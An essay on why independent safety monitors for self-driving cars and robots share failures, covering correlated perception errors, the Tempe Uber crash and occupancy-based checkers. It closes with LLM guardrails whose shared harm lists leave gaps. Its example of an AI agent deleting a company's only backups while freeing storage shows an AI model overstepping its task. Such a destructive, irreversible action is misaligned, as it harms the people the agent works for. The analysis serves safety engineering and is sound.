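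Proving a rate of 1 in 1,000 by driving takes as long as the tests that proof was meant to replace. Littlewood and colleagues require 4,600 trials for that rate, and each trial here would be a failure of the camera channel. The channel fails once in 10,000 hours, so the test needs 46 million hours of driving, which would take a fleet of 100 cars running day and night more than 50 years. Engineers can speed this up by driving in bad weather or inserting faults, but then the result depends on whether they chose the right conditions.

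Multiplying the two rates also makes an unstated assumption about how long a failure lasts. If each channel fails independently at a rate of λ per hour and stays faulty for τ hours, their faults will overlap about 2λ²τ times per hour of driving. Weast's figure of once in 100 million hours corresponds to faults that last half an hour. Suppose instead that a sensor knocked out of alignment goes unnoticed for 100 hours of driving. With λ at 1 in 10,000, faults will then overlap about once every 500,000 hours, which is only ten times better than the human figure. Undetected faults therefore weaken redundancy even when they are uncorrelated, and finding them quickly may help as much as making them rarer.

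A second channel is still useful. Even with ρ at 0.01, the pair fails a hundred times less often than either channel alone. But Weast's calculation doesn't justify the claim that the pair fails only once in 100 million hours.

### What separate sensors still share

The two channels in Weast's design use different sensors, but all of them are on the same car and exposed to the same weather. Possenti and colleagues suggest that redundancy works reasonably well against isolated environmental conditions, but their catalogue lists rain, snow, airborne dust, dirt and condensation as problems for all three sensor types, though radar copes much better than the other two. Fog affects both cameras and LiDAR. In thick fog, the camera channel may fail, and the backup channel, which was designed to use radar and LiDAR together, may be left with radar alone.

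A shared mount can also give both channels the same error. If the cameras and the LiDAR sit on the same roof rack and the rack bends, their data will shift in the same direction, and both channels will put the pedestrian in the same wrong place. Comparing the channels would more easily catch a knock to only one sensor.

A shared clock can hide old data. To reject stale measurements, a monitor has to compare the time of each measurement with the current time. *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), notes that this requires aligned clocks. If a faulty clock stamps delayed data from both channels as new, all of it will pass the check.

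Power failures are usually easier to notice. Another survey with the same main title, *Physical AI* (2026), lists low voltage as a cause of unexpected shutdown. But noticing a shutdown does little good if the same battery powers both channels and the brakes that are supposed to stop the car.

Designers can easily overlook the map because it isn't a sensor. Weast includes a high-definition map among the inputs to the world model. If both channels use the same map and road workers have moved a lane since it was made, both may place the car in the old lane. The programs that interpret the sensors may also have similar weaknesses, even when one processes camera images and the other processes laser points.

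All these estimates assume that failures are accidental. *From bits to atoms* (2026), a survey of robot safety and security, warns that false sensor signals can affect a machine's perception, decisions and control. An attacker who can interfere with several sensors will do so at the same moment, so a low correlation between failures in ordinary driving is little evidence that sensors won't fail together in an attack. Cryptographic signatures can show that data came from the right sensor, but not that the sensor measured correctly.

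### Robots and safety scanners

Factories have long used safety monitors that don't rely on the robot's model of its surroundings. A safety-rated laser scanner, for example, sweeps a beam across the floor area around a machine and measures the distance to whatever it hits. If anything is inside a set zone, the scanner stops the machine through its own circuit. It doesn't need to identify what it detects, so it can't mistake a person for something harmless.

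The zone has to be large enough for the robot to stop in time. Under the standards for collaborative robots, which Gao and colleagues describe, its size depends on the speeds of the person and the robot, the reaction and stopping times, and the measurement uncertainty. Suppose a person walks towards a robot arm at 1.6 metres per second while the arm moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm another 0.4 seconds to stop. In that half-second the person covers 0.8 metres. The arm covers 0.1 metres before it starts to brake and about 0.2 metres while braking. The scanner must therefore detect the person at least 1.1 metres away, plus a margin for error.

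Other monitors use the robot's own estimate of its position. A warehouse robot might be allowed to drive fast in an empty aisle but have to slow down near a packing station. The monitor enforces the speed limit by comparing the estimated position with a map. If the wheels slip and the estimate is off by two metres, the robot will enter the packing area at full speed, and the monitor won't detect the violation. A scanner on the robot measures distances from the robot itself, so this error doesn't affect its readings.

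Gao and colleagues include stale position estimates, sensor failures and failed handovers of control among the hazards of robots. In their example, a robot reaches for an object using an old estimate of the object's position, which is dangerous if a hand has since entered the workspace. The cause may be late data or a wrong model, and these need different remedies. A timestamp shows how old an estimate is, but not whether it is correct.

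Some safety metrics in robotics don't account for this kind of dependence. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) proposes a score for the share of critical hazards that have a barrier which works without the robot's learned control software. Both a scanner that stops the robot and an independently evaluated safety filter count as barriers, but the filter could use the robot's own position estimate. A robot could therefore score 100% even if one wrong position estimate would defeat several of its barriers. The paper warns that a barrier is only as dependable as the sensing, timing and integrity of the channel behind it.

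Mathematical guarantees can have the same gap. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the Simplex pattern by letting the trusted safety layer use some results from the machine-learning software. Its safety proof assumes that certain functions are independent, but the paper's example is lane and obstacle detection, which use the same sensor inputs. The proof also assumes that the safety layer never produces a fault within the conditions for which engineers have verified it. A frozen camera would therefore have to fall outside those conditions, and something else would have to detect that.

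A scanner that sweeps a flat plane can miss a forklift blade raised above the beam or a staircase going down. It also stops for a cardboard box as readily as for a person, which is tolerable in a factory, where people can keep the floor clear, but not on a busy street. A scanner can also lose its independence if its settings depend on the robot's own software. For example, a mobile robot's scanner may cover a short zone at low speed and a longer one at high speed. If the software reports too low a speed, the scanner will cover the short zone while the robot is moving too fast to stop within it. A separate safety-rated speed sensor removes that dependence.

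## When both rely on the same or similarly trained perception models

A safety scanner can act on raw distances, but most monitors for cars need the positions and speeds of nearby cars and pedestrians to judge a planned movement. A perception model, usually a neural network, has to work these out from the sensor data. If the monitor takes them from the driving software's world model, it inherits all of that model's mistakes. Giving the monitor a separately trained network helps less than one might expect, because the two networks tend to fail on the same objects.

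### A rule that checks the plan

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of formal driving rules that a monitor can use to check planned movements. Three Mobileye researchers, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), introduced it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. It turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, beginning with the rule against hitting someone from behind. A car must keep far enough back to stop safely even if the car in front suddenly brakes hard. The minimum gap is

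d = v·t + ½·a·t² + (v + a·t)²/(2b) − w²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car. The rear car takes t seconds to respond, and in the worst case it accelerates at a during that time. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than B.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second. The response time is 0.5 seconds, a is 2 metres per second squared, b is 4 and B is 8. The rear car covers 10.25 metres before it starts to brake and 55.1 metres while braking, and the front car covers 25 metres before it stops. The minimum gap is therefore about 40.4 metres.

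If the gap is shorter than this, the rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b* or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that always does this will never hit the car in front, as long as the car in front doesn't reverse or brake harder than *B*. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, has separate safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars travelling towards each other.

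These proofs cover driving decisions and assume the positions and speeds are correct. Under RSS, the software also calculates a separate limit for each road user and obeys the strictest. This keeps the calculation fast, but if a pedestrian is missing from the world model, the software calculates no limit for them.

Suppose the car in front is 60 metres away when a pedestrian steps into the gap at 50 metres. If the monitor treats the pedestrian as a stationary obstacle, w is zero and the minimum gap rises to 65.4 metres, so the car has to brake. If the perception model misses the pedestrian, the monitor compares the 60-metre gap to the car in front with a minimum of 40.4 metres and lets the car continue. The car could still stop in about 35 metres by braking at 8 metres per second squared, but it receives no command to brake.

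Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with perception separately, by requiring at least two independent subsystems to detect each object. They expect to need about 100,000 hours of recorded driving to prove a rate of one death per billion hours, instead of the billion hours that direct testing would take. Like Weast's calculation, their estimate depends on the subsystems failing independently.

### Networks trained separately

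Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) tested that assumption on neural networks in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*. They estimate that showing directly that a car's perception is safe enough would take at least 1.5 trillion labelled images. With two independent subsystems, about 52 million would be enough, but an error correlation of only 0.01 would raise the number to about 37 billion. As with Weast's two channels, proving that the correlation is low enough would take about as much data as testing directly.

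They used EMNIST, a collection of handwritten letters, and CIFAR10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. They trained pairs of simple networks, varying the training images, the architecture (one network had an extra layer) and the method of setting the initial weights. They repeated each combination ten times. The last column for each dataset below is calculated from their averages with the formula for coincident failures, assuming that both networks in a pair are equally accurate.

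| What differed within the pair | EMNIST: ρ | Average accuracy | Both fail | CIFAR10: ρ | Average accuracy | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the random run | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.73 | 72.3% | 22% |
| Initialisation method | 0.71 | 91.2% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 72.2% | 23% |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 91.1% | 6.5% | 0.74 | 72.1% | 23% |
| Training images | 0.58 | 89.7% | 6.5% | 0.66 | 66.1% | 26% |
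| All three | 0.58 | 89.6% | 6.5% | 0.65 | 66.3% | 26% |

Changing the architecture or the initialisation made no real difference. Training the networks on separate images lowered the correlation between their failures, but also lowered their accuracy. For the letters, the two effects cancelled out, and for the photographs, both networks failed together more often than before. Gottschalk and colleagues had tried to keep the amount of training data equal, so it isn't clear why accuracy fell. A company that collected plenty of new data for its monitor might avoid this loss of accuracy.

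They also checked whether the correlation depended on the networks' confidence, by sorting the test images into eight equal groups according to how evenly the two networks spread their probability over the possible answers. In the more confident half of the letters, ρ was at least 0.98, even for pairs that differed in all three respects. So when both networks were confident and one was wrong, the other was almost always wrong too. Some of these shared failures may be mislabelled images, where both networks gave the right answer but were marked wrong. Still, this kind of redundancy would give very little protection to a monitor that accepts its network's answer whenever the network is confident.

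In the least confident group, ρ for the same pairs fell to 0.27 for letters and 0.23 for photographs. If shared difficulty were the only cause, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model, ρ should have fallen to zero among equally hard images. But with only eight groups, some images in each group are still harder than others.

### Training networks to fail differently

Gottschalk and colleagues then tried to remove the correlation directly. They added a training penalty that grew when one network gave a wrong answer and the other assigned that answer a high probability. With the largest penalty, ρ for the letters fell below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from about 91% to 72%. By the same formula, a pair with 72% accuracy and a ρ just under 0.3 fails together on about 14% of letters, twice as often as the ordinary pair.

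A mild penalty worked better. It lowered ρ to around 0.5, and the pair's joint accuracy rose by almost one percentage point from about 93.5%. Nearly all the change came from uncertain cases. In the least confident group of letters, ρ dropped from 0.44 to 0.07, while in the most confident groups it stayed at 1.

Adding more networks didn't solve the problem either. With five ordinary networks, about 4% of letters got a wrong answer from every network. If five equally accurate networks made errors independently, they would all be wrong on fewer than one letter in 100,000.

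Giving the networks different views worked much better than any change to the training. Gottschalk and colleagues used 3D-MNIST, a set of three-dimensional digits. They rotated each digit to five angles, flattened each view into an image and trained one network per angle. The average correlation was about 0.25 without any penalty, and adding the penalty didn't improve the group. Individual networks were right on 70% to 82% of digits, and their combined answer was right on 89%. By comparison, combining five networks that classified letters had raised accuracy only from 91% to 92%.

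All five networks failed together on about 3% of digits, compared with about 0.1% if their failures had been independent. This happened even though conditions were easy for redundancy, with no weather or shared mount affecting all five views.

These are small academic datasets with one object in each image, and Gottschalk and colleagues call their results preliminary. The exact correlations won't carry over to a car. But independence fails for handwritten letters, so there is little reason to assume it on the road.

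### Camera and LiDAR detectors on the road

Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) measured shared misses on real sensor data in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*. They ran a camera-only detector and a LiDAR-only detector on the same scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and recorded whether both, one or neither found each of 187,544 labelled objects.

The camera detector missed 53.6% of the objects and the LiDAR detector missed 39.8%. If the misses had been independent, both would have missed 21.3%. They actually missed 31.2%, which gives a ρ of about 0.40. The figures in this table follow from the counts that Cao and colleagues report:

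| Distance from the car | Camera misses | LiDAR misses | Both miss | ρ | Camera's misses that LiDAR catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 0.16 | 72% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 0.29 | 54% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 0.36 | 43% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 0.51 | 24% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 0.40 | 42% |

If the driving software used the camera detector and an RSS monitor used the LiDAR detector, the monitor could act on 42% of the objects the driving software missed. It could act on none of them if the two shared a world model, but 42% is still far from what people usually mean by an independent check.

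The monitor would also do worst at long range. At more than 50 metres, the LiDAR detector found only a quarter of what the camera detector had missed, and the car in the earlier example, travelling at 20 metres per second, needs 65 metres to stop for a stationary obstacle.

The pedestrian results also show why ρ is a poor substitute for coverage. Although ρ was lower for pedestrians than for cars (0.31 versus 0.49), the LiDAR detector caught a smaller share of the pedestrians that the camera detector missed (36% versus 46% for cars), because it missed more pedestrians overall.

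The miss rates count single moments, so they don't show whether a car that misses an object at 60 metres finds it at 40. They also depend on the detectors and on how strictly a match is defined. When Cao and colleagues used stronger detectors, the share of objects that both missed fell. They had no weather or lighting data for individual objects, so the study can't isolate the effect of fog or darkness.

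It also counts only missed objects, although a detector can report objects that aren't there or put real ones in the wrong place. These other errors make joint reliability harder to define for several detectors than for several classifiers. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) proposes two new metrics for it and leaves the search for the best combinations of images and models to later work.

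### Why the mistakes coincide

Distance is the simplest reason both detectors miss the same object. A distant object covers few pixels in a camera image and reflects few laser pulses. Both of Cao and colleagues' detectors missed 82% of distant pedestrians with few laser points on them. Designers can't remove this cause by training the networks separately, although better sensors would help.

Similar training data can also lead both models to make the same mistakes. When Gottschalk and colleagues gave each network its own images, they still drew both sets from one collection, so anything rare in one set was probably rare in the other. Two companies that record their own data on different roads would avoid some of this overlap, but both would still record a lot of ordinary traffic and very few overturned lorries.

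Both networks can also learn the same mistake from their labels. Suppose annotators don't label pedestrians who are mostly hidden behind parked cars. Two networks trained on those labels may both learn to ignore such pedestrians. If the same annotators label the test images, these cases won't count as failures, and the measured correlation between the networks' errors will be lower than the true correlation.

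Some scenes are hard for almost any observer, so even a monitor as different from a neural network as a human being can find the same scene difficult. In a 2016 crash, Tesla's Autopilot failed to detect a lorry with white sides against a bright sky. According to *A Method for the Runtime Validation of AI-based Environment Perception* (Aslam, Buragohain and colleagues, 2024), the driver, who was supposed to be the monitor, didn't recognise it either. The crash is only suggestive, because the driver may not have been watching the road.

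### Comparing detectors while the car drives

A monitor can also compare the outputs of two detectors. If one reports a pedestrian and the other doesn't, at least one of them is wrong. The monitor doesn't need to know what is actually there to make this comparison, so the car can do it while driving.

Aslam and colleagues built such a monitor for a one-eighth-scale model car. One network produced a list of objects from a camera, and another produced a list from a LiDAR camera. The monitor removed objects outside a zone around the car, then compared the class, distance, width and height of the rest. The two channels were only partly separate, because both networks used the same small detector design, YOLO Nano, and the distances came from the LiDAR camera, apparently for both lists. An error in that camera's measurements could therefore give an object the same wrong distance on both lists.

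The monitor worked as intended in three tests, with the car and all objects standing still. It raised an alarm when only the LiDAR camera detected a wooden dummy in the zone. It raised no alarm when the dummy was outside the zone, or when both channels detected a traffic light. None of the tests had an object in the zone that both channels missed. The monitor would raise no alarm in that case, because both lists would be empty and its program counts two empty lists as consistent.

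Comparing two detectors' outputs is less likely to reveal an object that both missed than one that both mislabeled, because the wrong labels may differ. If both detectors miss a pedestrian, their outputs always agree. In Cao and colleagues' data, 31.0% of the objects were found by exactly one detector and 31.2% by neither, so a comparison would flag about half of the objects that at least one detector missed.

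The comparison would also produce far too many alarms for the car to brake for each one. Limiting it to a zone around the car reduces the number of alarms but gives the car less warning.

### The Apollo experiments

*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) tested comparison on a much larger system, version 7 of Baidu's open-source driving software Apollo, in a driving simulator. Apollo makes separate lists of obstacles from a camera, a LiDAR and a radar, then fuses them into a fourth list. The monitor compared all six pairs of lists. It ran three checks on each pair, for a different number of objects, positions more than 2.5 metres apart and conflicting classes, which made 18 checks.

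Half of these checks compare a sensor's list with the fused list, which Apollo makes from the sensors' lists. They can catch fusion mistakes, but if all three sensors miss an object, the fused list will normally lack it too.

To work out which list was wrong, Antonante and colleagues had a program infer the most likely set of faults from the results of all the checks. They calculated that such a program can always correctly identify up to five simultaneous faults if every check fails whenever one of its lists is faulty. The number drops to three if a check may pass when everything it compares is faulty, as happens when two detectors make the same mistake. If a check may pass despite any fault, there is no guarantee that the program will identify the faults correctly.

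The simulated scenes included an overturned truck, a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle, and two turkeys on the road, at various times of day and in rain and fog. On 165 test samples, the best method correctly judged 93.3% of the possible faults as present or absent, with 96.7% for faults in the lists and 83.0% for faults in the modules that produced them. These percentages overstate how well the method finds faults, because they also count absent faults that it correctly left out. It identified only about 67% of the faults that were present, and about 85% of the faults it reported were real.

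A simple rule that raised an alarm whenever any check failed correctly determined whether anything was wrong 89.1% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the method that was best at identifying faults. That method sometimes treated a failed check as a false alarm.

In another scene, a deer crossed a straight road. As the car approached, the radar detected the deer but the camera didn't, so the monitor, which compared the two, raised an alarm 7.19 seconds before the collision. The car was travelling at 8.43 metres per second and needed only about 1.4 seconds to stop, but the monitor did not control the brakes. In ten more runs at different times of day and in different weather, the alarm came an average of 7.54 seconds before the collision, and there were no false alarms.

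The alarm stopped as the vehicle got closer to the deer. The deer had left the radar's field of view and entered the LiDAR's, and for a few metres neither the LiDAR detector nor the camera detector found it. Their lists of detected objects matched, so the checks passed. The alarm returned when the deer came back into the radar's view.

A car that braked at the first alarm would have stopped in time, but one that waited for a steady alarm, to avoid braking for every brief disagreement, might have continued as if the danger had passed once the alarm stopped. Antonante and colleagues suggest designing the check to account for the fact that an obstacle is unlikely to vanish just because it has left a sensor's view. This works only if some detector has found the obstacle at least once. If the radar had never detected the deer, the monitor would have needed other evidence, such as raw distance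 readings showing an unidentified solid object in the lane.

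## When both use the same categories and the same definition of danger

An object detector reports the kinds of object its developers named, and the driving software uses those names to predict how each object will move. The names and the rules for predicting movement from them make up the system's ontology. Two components can have different sensors, code and training images and still share an ontology, because it usually comes from documents that predate both components.

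A detector's categories come from a list of classes written by engineers and a labelling guide for annotators, which settles whether a person on a scooter counts as a pedestrian. The definition of danger comes from a hazard analysis, in which safety engineers list what could go wrong and turn each entry into a requirement. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) contains a table of hazards and safety goals for cars. For the hazard that the car fails to detect objects in unseen conditions, the safety goal is to detect and classify objects reliably in unseen scenarios. Nobody can test that goal directly, so someone has to replace it with a list of particular objects and situations. If the driving team and the monitor team both work from that list, they will both overlook whatever it omits.

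Sometimes the shared categories leave out a whole type of obstacle. In March 2018 an SUV with partial automation hit a crash attenuator, a cushion at the end of a road barrier, in Mountain View, California. The official collision-avoidance tests had a similar gap. A letter from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA (2020), quotes a recommendation from accident investigators to add common obstacles such as traffic safety hardware to those tests. A monitor could have passed the old tests without detecting a crash attenuator.

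In other cases the categories exist but the boundary between them is in the wrong place. If software predicts that pedestrians will cross a lane and bicycles will travel along it, it may predict the wrong path for a person pushing a bicycle.

A definition of danger can also omit a hazard even when every object is labeled correctly. For example, a ball rolling out between two parked cars is harmless, but a child may be running after it. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that a perception model whose task is to follow lanes and the vehicle ahead underreports hazards outside that task. Adding a class for crash attenuators would not fix this underreporting.

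### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's software had reported no sensor failure. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away.

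Uber's software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other", meaning unknown. It normally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane. It treated an "other" object as stationary and ignored it unless it was already in the car's path. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, it could still predict such a pedestrian's path from their measured speed, but only while it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it stopped using the object's earlier positions.

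| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from LiDAR, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
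| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The pedestrian's positions alone would have shown something moving from left to right across the road, but the software lost that evidence each time it reclassified her. At 1.5 seconds before impact, it planned to steer around her on the right, the side she was walking towards.

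The NTSB gives three reasons for the wrong predictions: the software never classified her as a pedestrian, it dropped her tracking history, and it could not assign anyone the goal of crossing away from a crosswalk. The crash therefore doesn't show how much the missing goal alone contributed to the wrong predictions. If the software had classified her as a pedestrian for a second or two, it might have predicted her path even without that goal.

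People at Uber knew that pedestrians crossed there. The company's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, their human operators had reported occasionally meeting people crossing away from crosswalks, and operator training covered the situation. But the software's design did not account for it.

The car was travelling at about 72 km/h. Based on the speeds in the NTSB's report, it was about 48 metres from the pedestrian 2.5 seconds before impact and needed about 28 metres to stop at 7 metres per second squared, the hardest braking Uber allowed the software. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and needed 27 metres to stop.

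Uber's rules for emergencies then delayed the response further. To avoid hard braking for false alarms, the software waited one second while it checked the hazard and gave the operator time to take over. It would then brake hard only if this could prevent the collision. Hard braking could no longer do so, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down, with a television show streaming on her phone, and took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h. Uber's definition of when to brake hard excluded collisions that the car could make less severe but not avoid.

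### A second checker with the same requirements, and one without

Suppose Uber had given a separate team its own LiDAR and asked it to build a monitor from the same requirements. The team might have written a better classifier that consistently identified a bicycle from the start. Its monitor would then have predicted that the bicycle would continue along the left lane, and would have raised no alarm until the woman pushing it was almost in front of the car. For most of those five seconds, neither the monitor nor the driving system would have detected any danger.

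The car already had a checker that Uber had not designed. Volvo's factory emergency braking system, City Safety, used its own radar and camera to look for vehicles, pedestrians, cyclists and large animals on a collision course. It was inactive whenever Uber's software was driving. According to Uber and Volvo, this was because their radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for which command to follow if both systems tried to brake.

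Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. City Safety braked 1.4 seconds before the expected impact and avoided the collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to get out of the way. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 16 km/h. Volvo was testing its own product, and the simulation assumed ideal sensors. But in a physical test by Thatcham Research, a British test centre, the same model of Volvo either avoided a dummy pushing a bicycle or slowed down considerably. City Safety differed from Uber's software in its sensors, code and braking rules, so these results don't show that different categories alone would have saved her.

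After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changed. It also moved its own radars to another frequency and agreed with Volvo on which braking command would take priority, so that City Safety could stay on. Uber reported that in a replay of the sensor data, the new software began braking more than four seconds before the original impact.

### Monitors that ask only whether space is occupied

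Like a factory's safety scanner, a car's monitor doesn't need to classify an obstacle as a pedestrian, a bicycle or a crash attenuator if its only job is to prevent collisions. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a short mathematical argument for this. A path is free of collisions if it stays outside the union of the regions that obstacles occupy, and that union is the same however one divides it into objects or names them.

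*Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving* (Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple monitor that divides a 100-by-100-metre area around the car into half-metre squares. It discards LiDAR points that come from the ground or from things the car can pass under, then marks the squares containing the remaining points as occupied. If an occupied square matches nothing on the driving software's list of objects, this suggests that the software has missed an object or put it in the wrong place.

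Buerkle and colleagues tested the monitor by adding errors to a correct list of objects in a simulator. Its grid check caught over 90% of errors that placed an object at least 0.7 metres too far away, and raised no false alarms until the random error in the objects' positions reached about 0.3 metres. A second check looked for physically implausible movement, such as impossible acceleration. It caught sudden speed errors above 2 metres per second, but reliably caught constant ones only above 6, twice the size they consider dangerous. The grid check took an average of 12 milliseconds on a fast desktop processor and 18 on a slower one of a type suitable for safety certification. The movement check took 5 and 13 milliseconds respectively. A car's sensors typically update every 50 to 100 milliseconds, so both checks are fast enough.

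This monitor relied on correctly removing the road surface from the LiDAR data, which turned out to be difficult. Buerkle, Oboril and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Perception*, addressed this with a hierarchy of filters. The first is a fixed rule that scores each LiDAR point by its height above the road and by how steeply the surface rises there. Points with high scores stay, and two neural networks help decide the ambiguous ones. The networks can add obstacles but can't remove one that the rule has clearly identified, so their mistakes can't hide it.

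They tested the monitor on recorded driving data with 3,046 labelled objects close enough to matter, up to 36 metres ahead. The rule alone, at its most sensitive, missed 4 objects and raised 539 false alarms. With the networks, the monitor still missed only 4, and false alarms fell to 59. They then combined it with PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in LiDAR data. PointPillars reports an object only if its confidence exceeds a threshold that the developers choose. The coverage column below follows from the reported counts:

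| PointPillars threshold | Missed by PointPillars | Missed by the combination | Monitor's coverage | False alarms, PointPillars alone | False alarms, combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 18 | 4 | 78% | 224 | 179 |
| 0.3 | 34 | 4 | 88% | 45 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 4 | 96% | 9 | 62 |
| 0.8 | 542 | 4 | 99% | 0 | 58 |

The monitor's coverage falls as the detector becomes more sensitive, although the monitor is the same in every row. A more sensitive detector misses fewer objects, and most of those it still misses are partly hidden, which are also hard for the monitor to detect. All 4 objects that the monitor missed were heavily hidden behind other vehicles that it had detected, so the car was in no immediate danger of hitting them.

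The test can't measure the main advantage of a monitor without classes, because when the monitor detects a real object that the annotators didn't label, the test counts it as a false alarm. Buerkle and colleagues suggest that some of their false alarms may be unlabelled real objects. So the annotators' categories affect the score even of a monitor that doesn't use them.

### A detector with stated limits

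Bansal and colleagues wanted a detector whose limits engineers could prove. They chose an existing program, Depth Clustering, which follows each vertical column of LiDAR points upwards from the road. It marks the start of an obstacle where the slope between neighbouring points changes by more than 10 degrees. They used the angles of the laser beams and the height of the sensor to calculate the minimum height at which the program is certain to detect an obstacle at a given distance. The result has roughly the form y ≥ ax + b, where y is the obstacle's height, x is its distance, and a and b depend on the equipment.

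This gives a maximum safe speed. If the program is certain to detect an obstacle at distance D (after subtracting a safety margin), the car brakes at a, and the computer takes L seconds to react, then

v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

In the simulation, with braking at 7.5 metres per second squared, a delay of 0.01 seconds and obstacles 0.75 metres tall, the limit was 17.71 metres per second, or about 64 km/h. This corresponds to a guaranteed detection distance of about 21 metres, even though the LiDAR had a range of 100 metres.

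Bansal and colleagues placed a stationary vehicle in the car's path and deleted it from the driving software's output. Below the speed limit, the monitor did as well as a car that braked from the first moment. They also ran the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by Waymo, a self-driving car company. Of the 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk, an automatic comparison flagged 163 as possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and judged that none was a real miss. They attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and the other 10 to the program splitting one vehicle into two. The result is strong for clear weather, but it depends partly on their own judgement of those 163 cases.

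Obstacle detection took an average of 7 milliseconds and at most 38, compared with 69 and 129 for the equivalent step in the driving software. The frequency of false alarms is less clear, because Bansal and colleagues did not count interventions. They plotted the car's speed in one run, which showed some extra braking. *Synergistic Simplex*, a later paper from the same research group, says that the design can slow a car substantially even when the driving software has made no mistake.

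### What the monitor still has to interpret

Deciding whether space is "occupied" takes some interpretation. The Buerkle monitor raised false alarms for low branches, roadside plants and spray behind another car. Steam from a manhole or heavy snowfall can also reflect laser pulses. A monitor will stop often if it brakes for all of these, but to ignore them it has to recognise what they are, which again requires categories.

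Fog causes the opposite problem. According to figures used by Bansal and colleagues, dense fog cuts a LiDAR's range to a hundredth, so 100 metres becomes 1. In their simulation, the lowest beam reaches the road 3.9 metres away. The program needs a point on the road before it can detect an obstacle, so the guarantee no longer holds. The monitor depends on another component to detect the fog.

The Buerkle monitor would not flag a hole or a missing section of bridge. These drop-offs are not objects, and its rule gives a score of zero to anything below the road surface. Height limits exclude other dangers. A person lying on the road is much less than 0.75 metres tall, so the limit of 64 km/h would not protect them. Bansal and colleagues leave it to regulators to set the minimum height that a car must detect. This makes the definition of danger a single number that anyone can inspect, but the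 driving software and the monitor may still share it.

Movement is harder for a monitor to handle if it doesn't classify objects. In Tempe, a monitor that checked only whether the car's path was occupied would have reacted when the pedestrian began to enter that path, about 1.5 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 28 metres away and needed about 27 to stop, so it would probably have hit her slowly or not at all. That would have been much better than what happened, but any delay in braking would have used up the margin.

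A monitor can react earlier by working out everywhere an object could move in the time the car needs to stop. Bansal and colleagues calculate this from the object's speed and maximum acceleration, though their guarantee covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away. The maximum acceleration depends on what the object is. A monitor that assumes every object can accelerate like a motorcycle will brake for people standing on the pavement.

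The monitor in *Synergistic Simplex* uses the driving software's lanes to avoid unnecessary braking. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, only releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane, and ignores the rest. This reintroduces a shared category, the lane, and a shared assumption that obstacles in the next lane are less dangerous. The pedestrian in Tempe was in the next lane until about 1.5 seconds before the impact. The paper's guarantee doesn't cover such a case because it holds only for obstacles that don't move.

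### Guardrails that share a list of harms

A guardrail for a language model has to decide whether a text is harmful, so somebody has to define harm. It can't rely on a physical test such as whether a space is occupied. Meta's Llama Guard 4, released in 2025, checks prompts and answers against 14 categories, including violent crimes, privacy and self-harm. Thirteen come from a list by MLCommons, an industry consortium, and the other covers abuse of tools that run code. The guardrail labels each text safe or unsafe and gives the category for unsafe ones.

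Suppose a developer uses the guardrail's 14 categories to choose examples for training an AI agent to refuse harmful requests. A user asks the agent to free up storage space, and it decides to delete the company's only backups. This is not a crime, a privacy violation or an attack on the computer, so the agent wasn't trained to avoid it and the guardrail has no category for it. Buying the guardrail from another company wouldn't help if that company had also started from the MLCommons list, since a public standard can spread the same omission across a whole industry.

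Requests near the boundary between categories also cause trouble. A question about how many painkillers are dangerous may come from a worried parent or from someone planning self-harm. If the written rules treat the question as ordinary medical information, the model will tend to answer it and the guardrail will tend to allow the answer.

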